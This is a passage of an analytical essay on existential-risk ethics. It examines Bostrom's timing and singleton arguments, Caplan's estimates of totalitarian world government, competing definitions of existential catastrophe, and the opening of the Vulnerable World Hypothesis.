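The balance changes for someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which creating more happy people is not a reason to act. In the first of two cases Bostrom considered, nobody alive in 2003 would live to enjoy the resources of space, and extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That disaster would be roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would have to compete with those causes for priority.

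In the other case, some people alive today would live long enough to benefit, perhaps because medicine learned to reverse aging. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%. If each survivor benefited enough, even a 1% chance could dominate the calculation, though he admitted that extra resources might stop making people much happier. Someone who accepts this reasoning has strong reasons both to prevent extinction and to hurry, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it.

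In his 2002 paper, Bostrom put the global death rate at 150,000 people a day, or about 0.9% of the world population each year. If everyone who lived long enough would receive the same enormous benefit, nearly 1% of the people then alive would miss it for each year of delay. By this rough calculation, removing the last percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of about one year, while a total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years.

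More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studied the same trade for existing people. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even high probabilities of catastrophe were often worth accepting. To use invented numbers, someone who expects to live 40 more years without the technology, or 1,000 with it, would raise their life expectancy by launching immediately as long as the risk of death is below 96%. Waiting can still be better if the technology is quickly becoming safer. Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom recommended developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

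In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had already written, in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he had set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk. In the discussion below it, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, and that he saw it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics.

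Maxipok leaves that part out. If a hundred-year pause would cut existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point, all things considered, and no other option would cut it more, the rule would recommend the pause, even though almost everyone now alive would die before it ended.

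## World government and the risk of lasting totalitarian rule, 2006 to 2008

An authority strong enough to enforce a ban like Joy's in every country might also be too strong for anyone to remove. Bostrom described how such an authority could help humanity and how it could go wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan then estimated how likely it was to become a lasting tyranny.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006, he said that a singleton would be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it cannot stop a great power from defying it. Even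 a government of the whole Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach.

The definition doesn't specify who rules or how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a moral code, without any government, if the code required followers to treat one another better than they treated outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could detect cheats, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom also included a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, which might do little more than guarantee security in the background.

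Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which countries pursuing their own interests produce a result they would all rather avoid. In an arms race, each country might prefer that nobody build a new weapon, but build it anyway for fear that its rivals will. An authority above them all could remove that fear, as Russell had argued in 1945. Bostrom thought a singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to colonize space and stop one state or group from using a technological lead to take everything for itself. It could also change which traits evolution favours, since competition will not necessarily select for the traits people value.

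The main danger of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, and their inventions may eventually reach it. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to limit the damage in these ways. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. But he also thought that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, and that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually.

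### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan set out his argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). He used "totalitarian" for regimes that tried to remake human nature, using an all-embracing ideology, a single party and police terror. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last very long. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or the world was just lucky. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

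Caplan thought it was mostly luck that totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war, and Hitler's generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. Caplan argued that if Hitler had been more cautious, he would have remained dictator for life, as Stalin and Mao did. Economic failure did not bring down the communist regimes. Their rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

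The leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in all but name, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not contain. Caplan called this the problem of succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders is willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

Caplan thought that new leaders often lost this willingness because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior party officials were especially likely to see this. A regime could cut itself off, like North Korea or communist Albania, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind. Eventually its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves. Hook had noted in 1962 that the resistance to Hitler relied on countries that were still free. In Caplan's account, free countries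 also weaken a dictatorship in peacetime by making its elite doubt it.

A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might make it safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid every change that might weaken us". Caplan thought that a few totalitarian states, like the three in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be more stable than those of the twentieth century, because each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies. If parts of these states broke away, however, one of the new countries might liberalize and make the rest look bad, which would put the arrangement at risk.

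Caplan thought secret sceptics inside the ruling party threatened a totalitarian regime more than dissidents did, and new technology could also help a regime deal with them. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them before they rose to the top, and life extension might make successors unnecessary. Later writers added that AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. Caplan did not think better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

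Caplan admitted that he had very few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was basically one data point. There is more evidence on autocracies in general. In *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of leadership change, such as coups and revolts, the figures were 43% and 32%. Among dictatorships without a strong party or military, 22% collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of the others.

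So waiting for a dictator to die is usually a poor way to end a regime. But these figures measure whether a regime stays in power, while Caplan was interested in whether it stays totalitarian. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, survived Mao's death and then gave up much of what he had stood for.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He also said how his estimate would change under various conditions.

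| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These estimates are Caplan's own judgments, not calculations from a model or a set of cases, and he said that answering the question involved guesswork. He gave numbers because they make disagreements clearer. His estimate of the risk is 250 times higher if the number of countries falls to one than if it never falls, which shows how much he feared political unification. Together, the estimates imply that he saw at most about a 20% chance of the number falling to one, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above his figure of 5%.

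He thought world government was unlikely soon, because countries were tending to split up, but plausible over a few centuries. The European Union had already moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and other regions might copy it. Problems too large for any one country would add to the pressure for world government. For example, a world environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

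Caplan worried most that exaggerated fears of catastrophe would become the reason for creating a world government. He pointed out that totalitarian movements had always claimed that the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could remove. He conceded that if humanity was doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he doubted that the danger was so great. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over the totalitarian one.

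The investor Peter Thiel gave a more lurid version of this warning in 2025, in lectures that Reason (2025) described. He said that the Antichrist would come to power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop", and named Bostrom among those who "argue for world government to stop science", although Bostrom considers a permanent end to technological progress an existential catastrophe.

### When maxipok rejects a world government

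Suppose a world government would halve the risk of extinction over the next thousand years by ending wars between states and controlling the most dangerous weapons. Caplan puts the risk of tyranny at 25% with a world government and 0.1% without one. This example uses his figures and assumes that extinction and tyranny cannot both happen, that there are no other catastrophes and, for now, that the tyranny would be permanent. The extinction risks in the table are invented.

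| Extinction risk without world government | Extinction risk with it | OK outcome without it | OK outcome with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 95.9% | 73% |
| 20% | 10% | 79.9% | 65% |
| 60% | 30% | 39.9% | 45% |

The survival-only rule recommends the world government in every row, but maxipok recommends it only in the last. Under maxipok, a world government is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of permanent tyranny. Here it raises the risk of tyranny by 24.9 percentage points, so halving the risk of extinction is enough only if that risk starts at about 50% or more. If it starts below 24.9%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

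These figures probably make the world government look worse than it should. Caplan's 0.1% applies only if the number of countries never falls in a thousand years, and rejecting one plan for unification does not guarantee that. If the risk of tyranny after a rejection is his overall 5%, the world government adds only 20 percentage points to it, and halving the risk of extinction is worthwhile if that risk starts at 40% or more.

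The assumption that the tyranny is permanent matters even more, because Caplan was estimating the chance of rule that lasts at least a thousand years. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a regime from which humanity can fully recover "a dark age in our story". Like Bostrom, he does not count it as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a fifth of these thousand-year tyrannies would be permanent and the rest would do no lasting damage. With Caplan's original figures, the world government then adds about 5 percentage points of existential risk, and halving the risk of extinction is worthwhile if that risk starts above about 10%. But maxipok gives no weight to the tyrannies that end, although some forty generations would live and die under each of them.

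Tyranny can also make other disasters more likely. Caplan noted that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He added that such states can respond very effectively to dangers they take seriously, as when Stalin quickly developed nuclear weapons. So a government that at first halved the risk of extinction might not keep it that low after it became despotic.

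### The case for coordination

Supporters of stronger world institutions think people already must choose between two kinds of freedom. Caplan quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who asked readers whether they would rather live without fear of a biological attack or without fear that international inspectors might search their freezers for anthrax. Inspections look like the easy choice when the question is put this way, but Caplan called this best-case thinking because the inspectors' powers could grow and nobody would have another country to escape to.

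Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, so the danger was that it would decay. Bostrom worried that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let one nation subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the first nation to make the breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough.

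This disagreement could reverse the result in the table. If a world without a planned government has a 15% chance of ending in permanent tyranny through conquest, and a well-designed federation has a 10% chance, maxipok favours the federation even if the federation does nothing to prevent extinction. Caplan now looks overconfident on this point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how very rapid technological and industrial growth could make one country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which would make it the world government in practice.

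It is harder to judge whether a constitution could keep a federation free. When Caplan previewed his chapter on Econlib (2005), one reader argued that a planned world government could divide power among its institutions, and that a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Both arguments are reasonable, and history cannot settle the matter because there has never been a world government.

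Caplan preferred to keep governments competing with one another. People and money can then leave badly run countries, and everyone can see which policies work. He pointed out that countries can have free trade without political union. But competition between governments also drives arms races, and he did not explain how independent states would end them.

### Later estimates

In the current version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) made a rough estimate for the next century. He gave a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, over which Clare's risk would add up to about 3% if it stayed the same in every century. Clare was also estimating the chance of rule that lasts indefinitely, a stricter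 condition than Caplan's. He stressed that he was very unsure of all three numbers, and that the last was low partly because he expected other people to resist.

Clare placed the problem below the organisation's highest priorities. A later profile from the same organisation, *Extreme power concentration* by Hadshar (2025), places rule by a tiny group that controls advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. Such a group would not need a totalitarian ideology, and Hadshar expects it would probably use its advantage to entrench itself.

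*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. These are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. The essay also argues that fanatical regimes tend to lose to open societies over time because they reject evidence and struggle to find allies, which fits Caplan's account of why isolated regimes fall behind. But it warns that this advantage may not last long enough to matter if a regime can first use superintelligent AI to entrench itself. A tyranny might then survive permanently in one part of the world, or of space, even with free neighbours.

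## Counting permanent loss of potential as catastrophe, 2002 to 2024

Someone who uses maxipok can share Caplan's fear of a permanent tyranny, because following the rule already means trying to avoid one. This is the main defence against the charge that maxipok would trade freedom or progress for survival. It works only if losing freedom or progress forever is an existential catastrophe, which depends on the definition. Bostrom classified the possible catastrophes in 2002 and again in 2013, and other philosophers have proposed definitions that differ on some of the most important cases.

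### Bostrom's classes of catastrophe

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues, but people never become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond those of humans today. In a shriek, they gain those abilities but achieve only a very narrow range of what is possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow decline in which a posthuman civilization loses nearly everything of value, perhaps because competition eliminates anyone who spends resources on unproductive activities such as play.

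A bad world government could cause either a crunch or a shriek. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement would cause a crunch if it took over the world, stopped technological progress, and used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom's example was the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. An intolerant world government would cause a shriek if it developed advanced technology but achieved very little of the good that the technology made possible. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he gave his shriek scenarios a substantial probability.

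The classes in Bostrom's 2013 paper depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered plague kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
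| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them permanently | Hostile aliens conquer a flourishing civilization |

A flawed realization has to be both dismal and irremediable. A world government that held a mature civilization to 2% of its potential value would not count if it fell after a century and people recovered fully. A permanent one that allowed 70% would not count either.

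Permanent stagnation requires no such judgment about value. It occurs if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, whether because civilization collapses for good, keeps collapsing and recovering, or stops progressing. A civilization is mature if it could develop and deploy every technology quickly, even if it chooses not to. Bostrom thought the loss from stagnation would be enormous because a mature civilization could settle space and use resources far more efficiently. A civilization confined to Earth might also die when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now.

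These classes do not make maxipok a general argument against world government. Bostrom also described futures that begin well and then decay because humanity splits into competing factions that nobody can reunite. The transition to maturity might be the last chance to form a singleton, so a world that fails to form one then could also lose almost everything.

### Keeping options open

Another of Bostrom's reasons to avoid permanent arrangements was that people may be badly wrong about what a good future would be. He argued that they should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognize value and steer towards it. Keeping a choice open until one knows more has what economists call option value. Extinction destroys all of this value, and a regime that nobody can change destroys nearly all of it.

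He illustrated the danger with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful but was badly flawed. This would be an existential risk even without war, accident or oppression. He wanted humanity to reach a position with much better judgment, coordination and technology, without corrupting its values on the way.

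Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or drift through space for even longer, but it can stay in midair only until its fuel runs out. If it burns just enough to hover, it will stay up a little longer and then crash, so it should burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, he thought humanity should look for a path to lasting safety, even if part of that path is less stable than standing still.

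The rocket analogy is a good reply to anyone who assumes that stopping progress is safe. But people who pause can use the time to build defences or repair their institutions, whereas a hovering rocket gains nothing from the delay. The analogy also depends on the destination being safe. If technological maturity turned out to be as dangerous as the present, the case for hurrying towards it would be much weaker.

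Bostrom accepted that the path might require more surveillance and coordination. He wrote that some dangers might even require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. But he warned that monitoring the whole world risked permanent stagnation and flawed realization under a repressive totalitarian regime. Both are among his own classes of catastrophe, so his classification counts against such a system. He warned of the same risks in giving an authority the power to censor dangerous information indefinitely. He did not say what safeguards would be adequate.

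### Potential and expected value

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization remains but is permanently stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". He divided such dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in, but they cannot escape it. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *1984*. In a desired dystopia, most people want it.

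Ord's examples of desired dystopias show that he did not think consent was enough. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists them. A world might adopt one fundamentalist religion forever, never recognize some serious injustice, or deliberately replace people with machines that cannot feel. Ord also included an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, if humanity's potential greatly exceeded what it had already achieved. He compared this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time, but the decision may ruin the rest of the child's life.

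Ord left the threshold vague, but wrote that in any existential catastrophe most of humanity's potential is gone and "very little remains". The Convergence Analysis post therefore puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that they can still be important.

"Potential" is hard to define when recovery is unlikely but possible. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if people eventually escaped and recovered, it would be odd to say that they had permanently lost their potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction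 of expected value, a definition Greaves later favoured.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and the regime leaves a 10% chance of recovering all of it and a 90% chance of getting nothing. The takeover reduces the expected value to 10. If the chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 10 is lost, which is a further existential catastrophe. If people escape, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story.

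In a 2024 analysis in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Greaves argued that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would have destroyed none of it, because that future could still happen. If it meant what humanity could expect to achieve by acting as well as possible from now on, the result would be just as strange, because a dictator who acted well would set everyone free.

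Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* raises a similar difficulty about lock-in. Defining lock-in as a society's inability to leave its present state misses cases where powerful people could change things but keep choosing not to. Bostrom's word "irremediable" should likewise cover a tyranny that a dictator could quickly end but never will.

Greaves stated the expected-value definition precisely. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, C its expected value if a certain event happens, and X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

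E − C > α(E − X),

where α is the threshold, such as 50% or 90%. The comparison with extinction gives the scale, so losing half of the expected value means doing half as much damage as extinction would. In the version she preferred, the loss must also be permanent. Otherwise a sadist who created an enormous number of people and tortured them for a few decades could cause an existential catastrophe without affecting anyone who lived afterwards.

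The probabilities in this definition are those the evidence supports, and only the event's effects count, not what it reveals. Greaves imagined a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent but has kept this secret, so its subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, they lose that hope, but the discovery does not make their future any worse, since the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over.

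### Four test cases

The table applies these definitions to four possible futures. For the permanent regimes, the percentages are losses of expected value compared with just before the regime began.

| Case | Bostrom's four classes | Ord's long-term potential | Expected value, with a threshold of 50% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent regime costs 95% of future value | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
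| A permanent regime costs 30% | Catastrophe only if it prevents technological maturity | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| A tyranny lasts 300 years and ends | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe only if escape seemed unlikely at the start |
| Humanity chooses a permanent plateau at a high level of welfare | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if far more was possible | Depends on the value of what humanity gives up |

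The defence of maxipok works well when the regime causes a 95% loss of potential. Even if the regime halves the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it lowers the probability of an OK outcome from 80% to zero, so maxipok rejects it. Small changes to the case can matter, though. If people have a 10% chance of escaping and recovering everything, the expected loss is 85.5%, which is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%.

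Maxipok can also give survival too little weight and so reject such a regime too readily. Suppose that extinction is 99% likely without the regime and impossible with it. Maxipok recommends refusing the regime, because a 1% chance of an OK outcome is better than none. But the regime has the higher expected value, since a guaranteed 5% of the possible value is worth more than a 1% chance of all of it.

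Most of the definitions do not count a regime that reduces the future's value by 30% as an existential catastrophe. If the regime halves the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 80% to 90%, so maxipok recommends it, even though expected value falls from 80 to 63. Bostrom's classes avoid this result only if the regime also prevents technological maturity, which has little to do with how the regime treats people. A government that abolished free speech could still count as OK if it encouraged engineers, but would be an existential catastrophe if it also banned advanced technology.

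Defenders of maxipok have a better reply based on moral uncertainty. Bostrom argued that if people reasonably judge that a future might be existentially bad, it should count as an existential risk, even if it would in fact be fine. Suppose the 30% is an average over two possibilities, a 25% chance that the regime would reduce future value by 95% and a 75% chance that it would reduce it by only about 8%. The probability of an OK outcome with the regime is then 67.5%, so following maxipok means rejecting the regime in favour of the 80% chance without it. This is a strength of the rule, because nobody planning a permanent world order could be sure how good it would be. But the counterexample still works if the loss is reliably close to 30%.

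A 300-year tyranny would take up a tiny part of a future that lasts a billion years. In 2002, Bostrom classed temporary tyrannies as endurable, but he added that if a desirable future has to include many of the people now alive, a delay that outlasts them could be an existential disaster, even if everything went smoothly afterwards. He said this raised a profound problem about value, which he did not try to settle.

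On the expected-value definition, whether the tyranny was an existential catastrophe depends on what people knew when it began. If they could tell that it would end after 300 years, the loss was too small to count. If they had good reason to think it would almost certainly last forever, its beginning was an existential catastrophe and its end a eucatastrophe. This is a sensible way to describe history, but maxipok defines an OK outcome as one that avoids existential catastrophe altogether, so the outcome in the second case would not be OK even though the tyranny ended.

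For example, suppose one policy carries a 30% risk of extinction. A second carries a 40% risk of a tyranny that would eliminate 95% of the future's value if it lasted, with a 30% chance that people would escape it and recover fully. Entering the tyranny more than halves the future's expected value, so it counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. The second policy therefore has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 70% for the first, so the first policy is better under maxipok. But the second has a 72% chance of eventually leading to a good future, because people would escape the tyranny in 12% of all cases.

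Defenders can avoid this by judging events by their actual consequences. Greaves considered a definition of this kind and noted some odd results. For example, helping a stranger cross the road might change who is born later and so lead to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. The helpful act would then be an existential catastrophe. She did not think this was a serious problem in practice, since nobody could have predicted it, and for maxipok such results seem acceptable if the definition avoids the original problem.

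A dictator who can at first hold power only briefly may also find ways to extend it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one who starts with enough power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work) to stay in power indefinitely. Someone applying maxipok has to count that risk from the beginning, even if most dictatorships end.

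**The voluntary plateau.** If people everywhere were healthy, free and happy, and decided to stop technological progress for good, this would be permanent stagnation under Bostrom's classes, however much they enjoyed it. The plateau would therefore not count as an OK outcome. Under maxipok, a course with a 70% chance of a splendid future and a 30% chance of extinction would be better than a perfectly safe plateau, even if people on the plateau had already achieved 80% of what is worth achieving.

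A voluntary plateau may not be permanent, because one generation's choice does not bind the next. If descendants who change their minds cannot restart progress, somebody must be stopping them, and the plateau begins to resemble a permanent regime. Bostrom also argued that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to remain between the minimum technology needed for survival and full technological maturity. It would probably advance or collapse eventually.

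### The threshold dilemma

If the threshold for catastrophe is high, maxipok permits large losses that fall just below it. With a threshold of 50%, it permits a permanent loss of 49% in exchange for any gain in safety, however small. The 5% loss in the Strong World Government case is far below that threshold.

Losses below the threshold can also accumulate. If three successive generations each accept a regime that eliminates 30% of the remaining value, 34% is left at the end. Together the three losses meet a 50% threshold for catastrophe, although none does alone. Defenders can treat the whole sequence as one slow catastrophe, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* argues that a catastrophe need not be sudden or even noticeable. But this view helps the first generation only if it can foresee what the others will do.

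Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. Suppose that any permanent shortfall of more than 1% from the best achievable future counts as a catastrophe. Maxipok then rules out a regime that permanently lowers the future's value by 2% but removes a 10% risk of extinction, even though the regime raises expected value from 90% to 98% of the best achievable. Putting a 2% loss in the same category as extinction is a mistake. Correcting it requires weighing each loss by its size as well as its probability, which is the same as calculating expected value.

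The expected-value definition leads to the same conclusion more directly. With a threshold of 20%, the regime that lowers the value of a surviving future by 30% and halves extinction risk does count as a catastrophe, since it reduces expected value from 80 to 63, a fall of about 21%. But someone has to calculate both expected values to discover this, and comparing them already shows that the regime is worse. With a threshold of zero, avoiding catastrophe just means never choosing anything that lowers expected value.

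Defenders can answer that a rule of thumb does not need a perfect threshold. People can often tell that extinction or a brutal permanent dictatorship would be far past any reasonable threshold, even when they cannot say whether some milder arrangement would destroy 20% or 40% of humanity's potential. This is a good reason to keep the concept for many decisions, but not to rely on it when the safer option itself brings a milder but permanent loss, because people then need to know how large that loss is.

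The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more broadly that the usual vocabulary began as a set of heuristics and now steers people towards those heuristics and away from expected-value analysis. Bostrom's own work gives this some support. He justified counting flawed futures as catastrophes by arguing that even persistent inefficiencies add up to very large losses over an astronomically long time. He thought a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth accepting for a "slightly more efficient long-term realization" of humanity's potential. That reasoning also applies to small permanent losses, but maxipok gives them no weight.

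### Disagreement about values

The defence also requires people to judge which futures are good. The fundamentalists in Bostrom's 2002 example might think their world government had saved humanity and that a secular, spacefaring civilization would be the real catastrophe. They and their opponents could both follow maxipok while working against each other. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that abstract definitions often hide such moral assumptions.

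Bostrom acknowledged that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. He compared it to "democracy", a term people can apply to clear cases without agreeing on its exact meaning. Almost everyone would agree, for instance, that humanity had failed if a few people lived miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology lay unused. He also thought that many moral outlooks gave reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. One was the philosopher Robert Adams's view that people owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future, including the hope for a more just society. Someone who holds that view can object to a permanent tyranny without calculating its effect on total happiness.

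Agreement on the worst cases helps less in judging the voluntary plateau. Bostrom defined permanent stagnation without moral terms, but he included it because he thought technological maturity would be enormously valuable, which is itself a moral judgment. Ord's use of "humanity" raises a similar worry about who counts. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. Including them makes the definition fairer but gives people more to disagree about when they judge whether a future is OK.

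Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, partly because some scientific discussions discourage moral language. Greaves was not convinced, because people who agreed on a descriptive list of catastrophes could still disagree about how bad each one would be.

She also pointed out that some people do not think extinction would be enormously bad, either because they see no loss in happy people never being born or because they weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness. Such people may still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as one of the worst things that could happen. But they could not measure its badness as a fraction of that of extinction, as the expected-value definition requires, and they would have little reason to follow a rule that treats the two as equally important to avoid.

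## Surveillance and global policing for a vulnerable world, 2018 to 2020

In 2013, Bostrom warned that a system for monitoring the whole world might lead to permanent tyranny. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated as a draft in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in 2019, he asked what kind of danger could make such a system worth having anyway. He imagined a society in which everybody wears a camera around the neck. Some critics think his reasoning about existential risk leads to a society like this.

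### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than wisdom. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

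Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. But nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

In this scenario, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the American government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, and perhaps execute people on the spot for possessing banned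 materials. People abandon the cities and live without electricity. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more of them.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

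That condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
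- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

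Bostrom chose this threshold because he thought that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale. But such destruction need not be an existential catastrophe, since 85% of humanity might survive and rebuild. Only a stricter version of the hypothesis, x-VWH, in which existential catastrophe happens by default, bears directly on maxipok. Bostrom mentions this version but sets it aside.

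He did not argue that either version is true. He called the main hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false.

### Types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorted the possible black balls by how the devastation would come about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
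| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear power that strikes first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15°C or more | Global governance |
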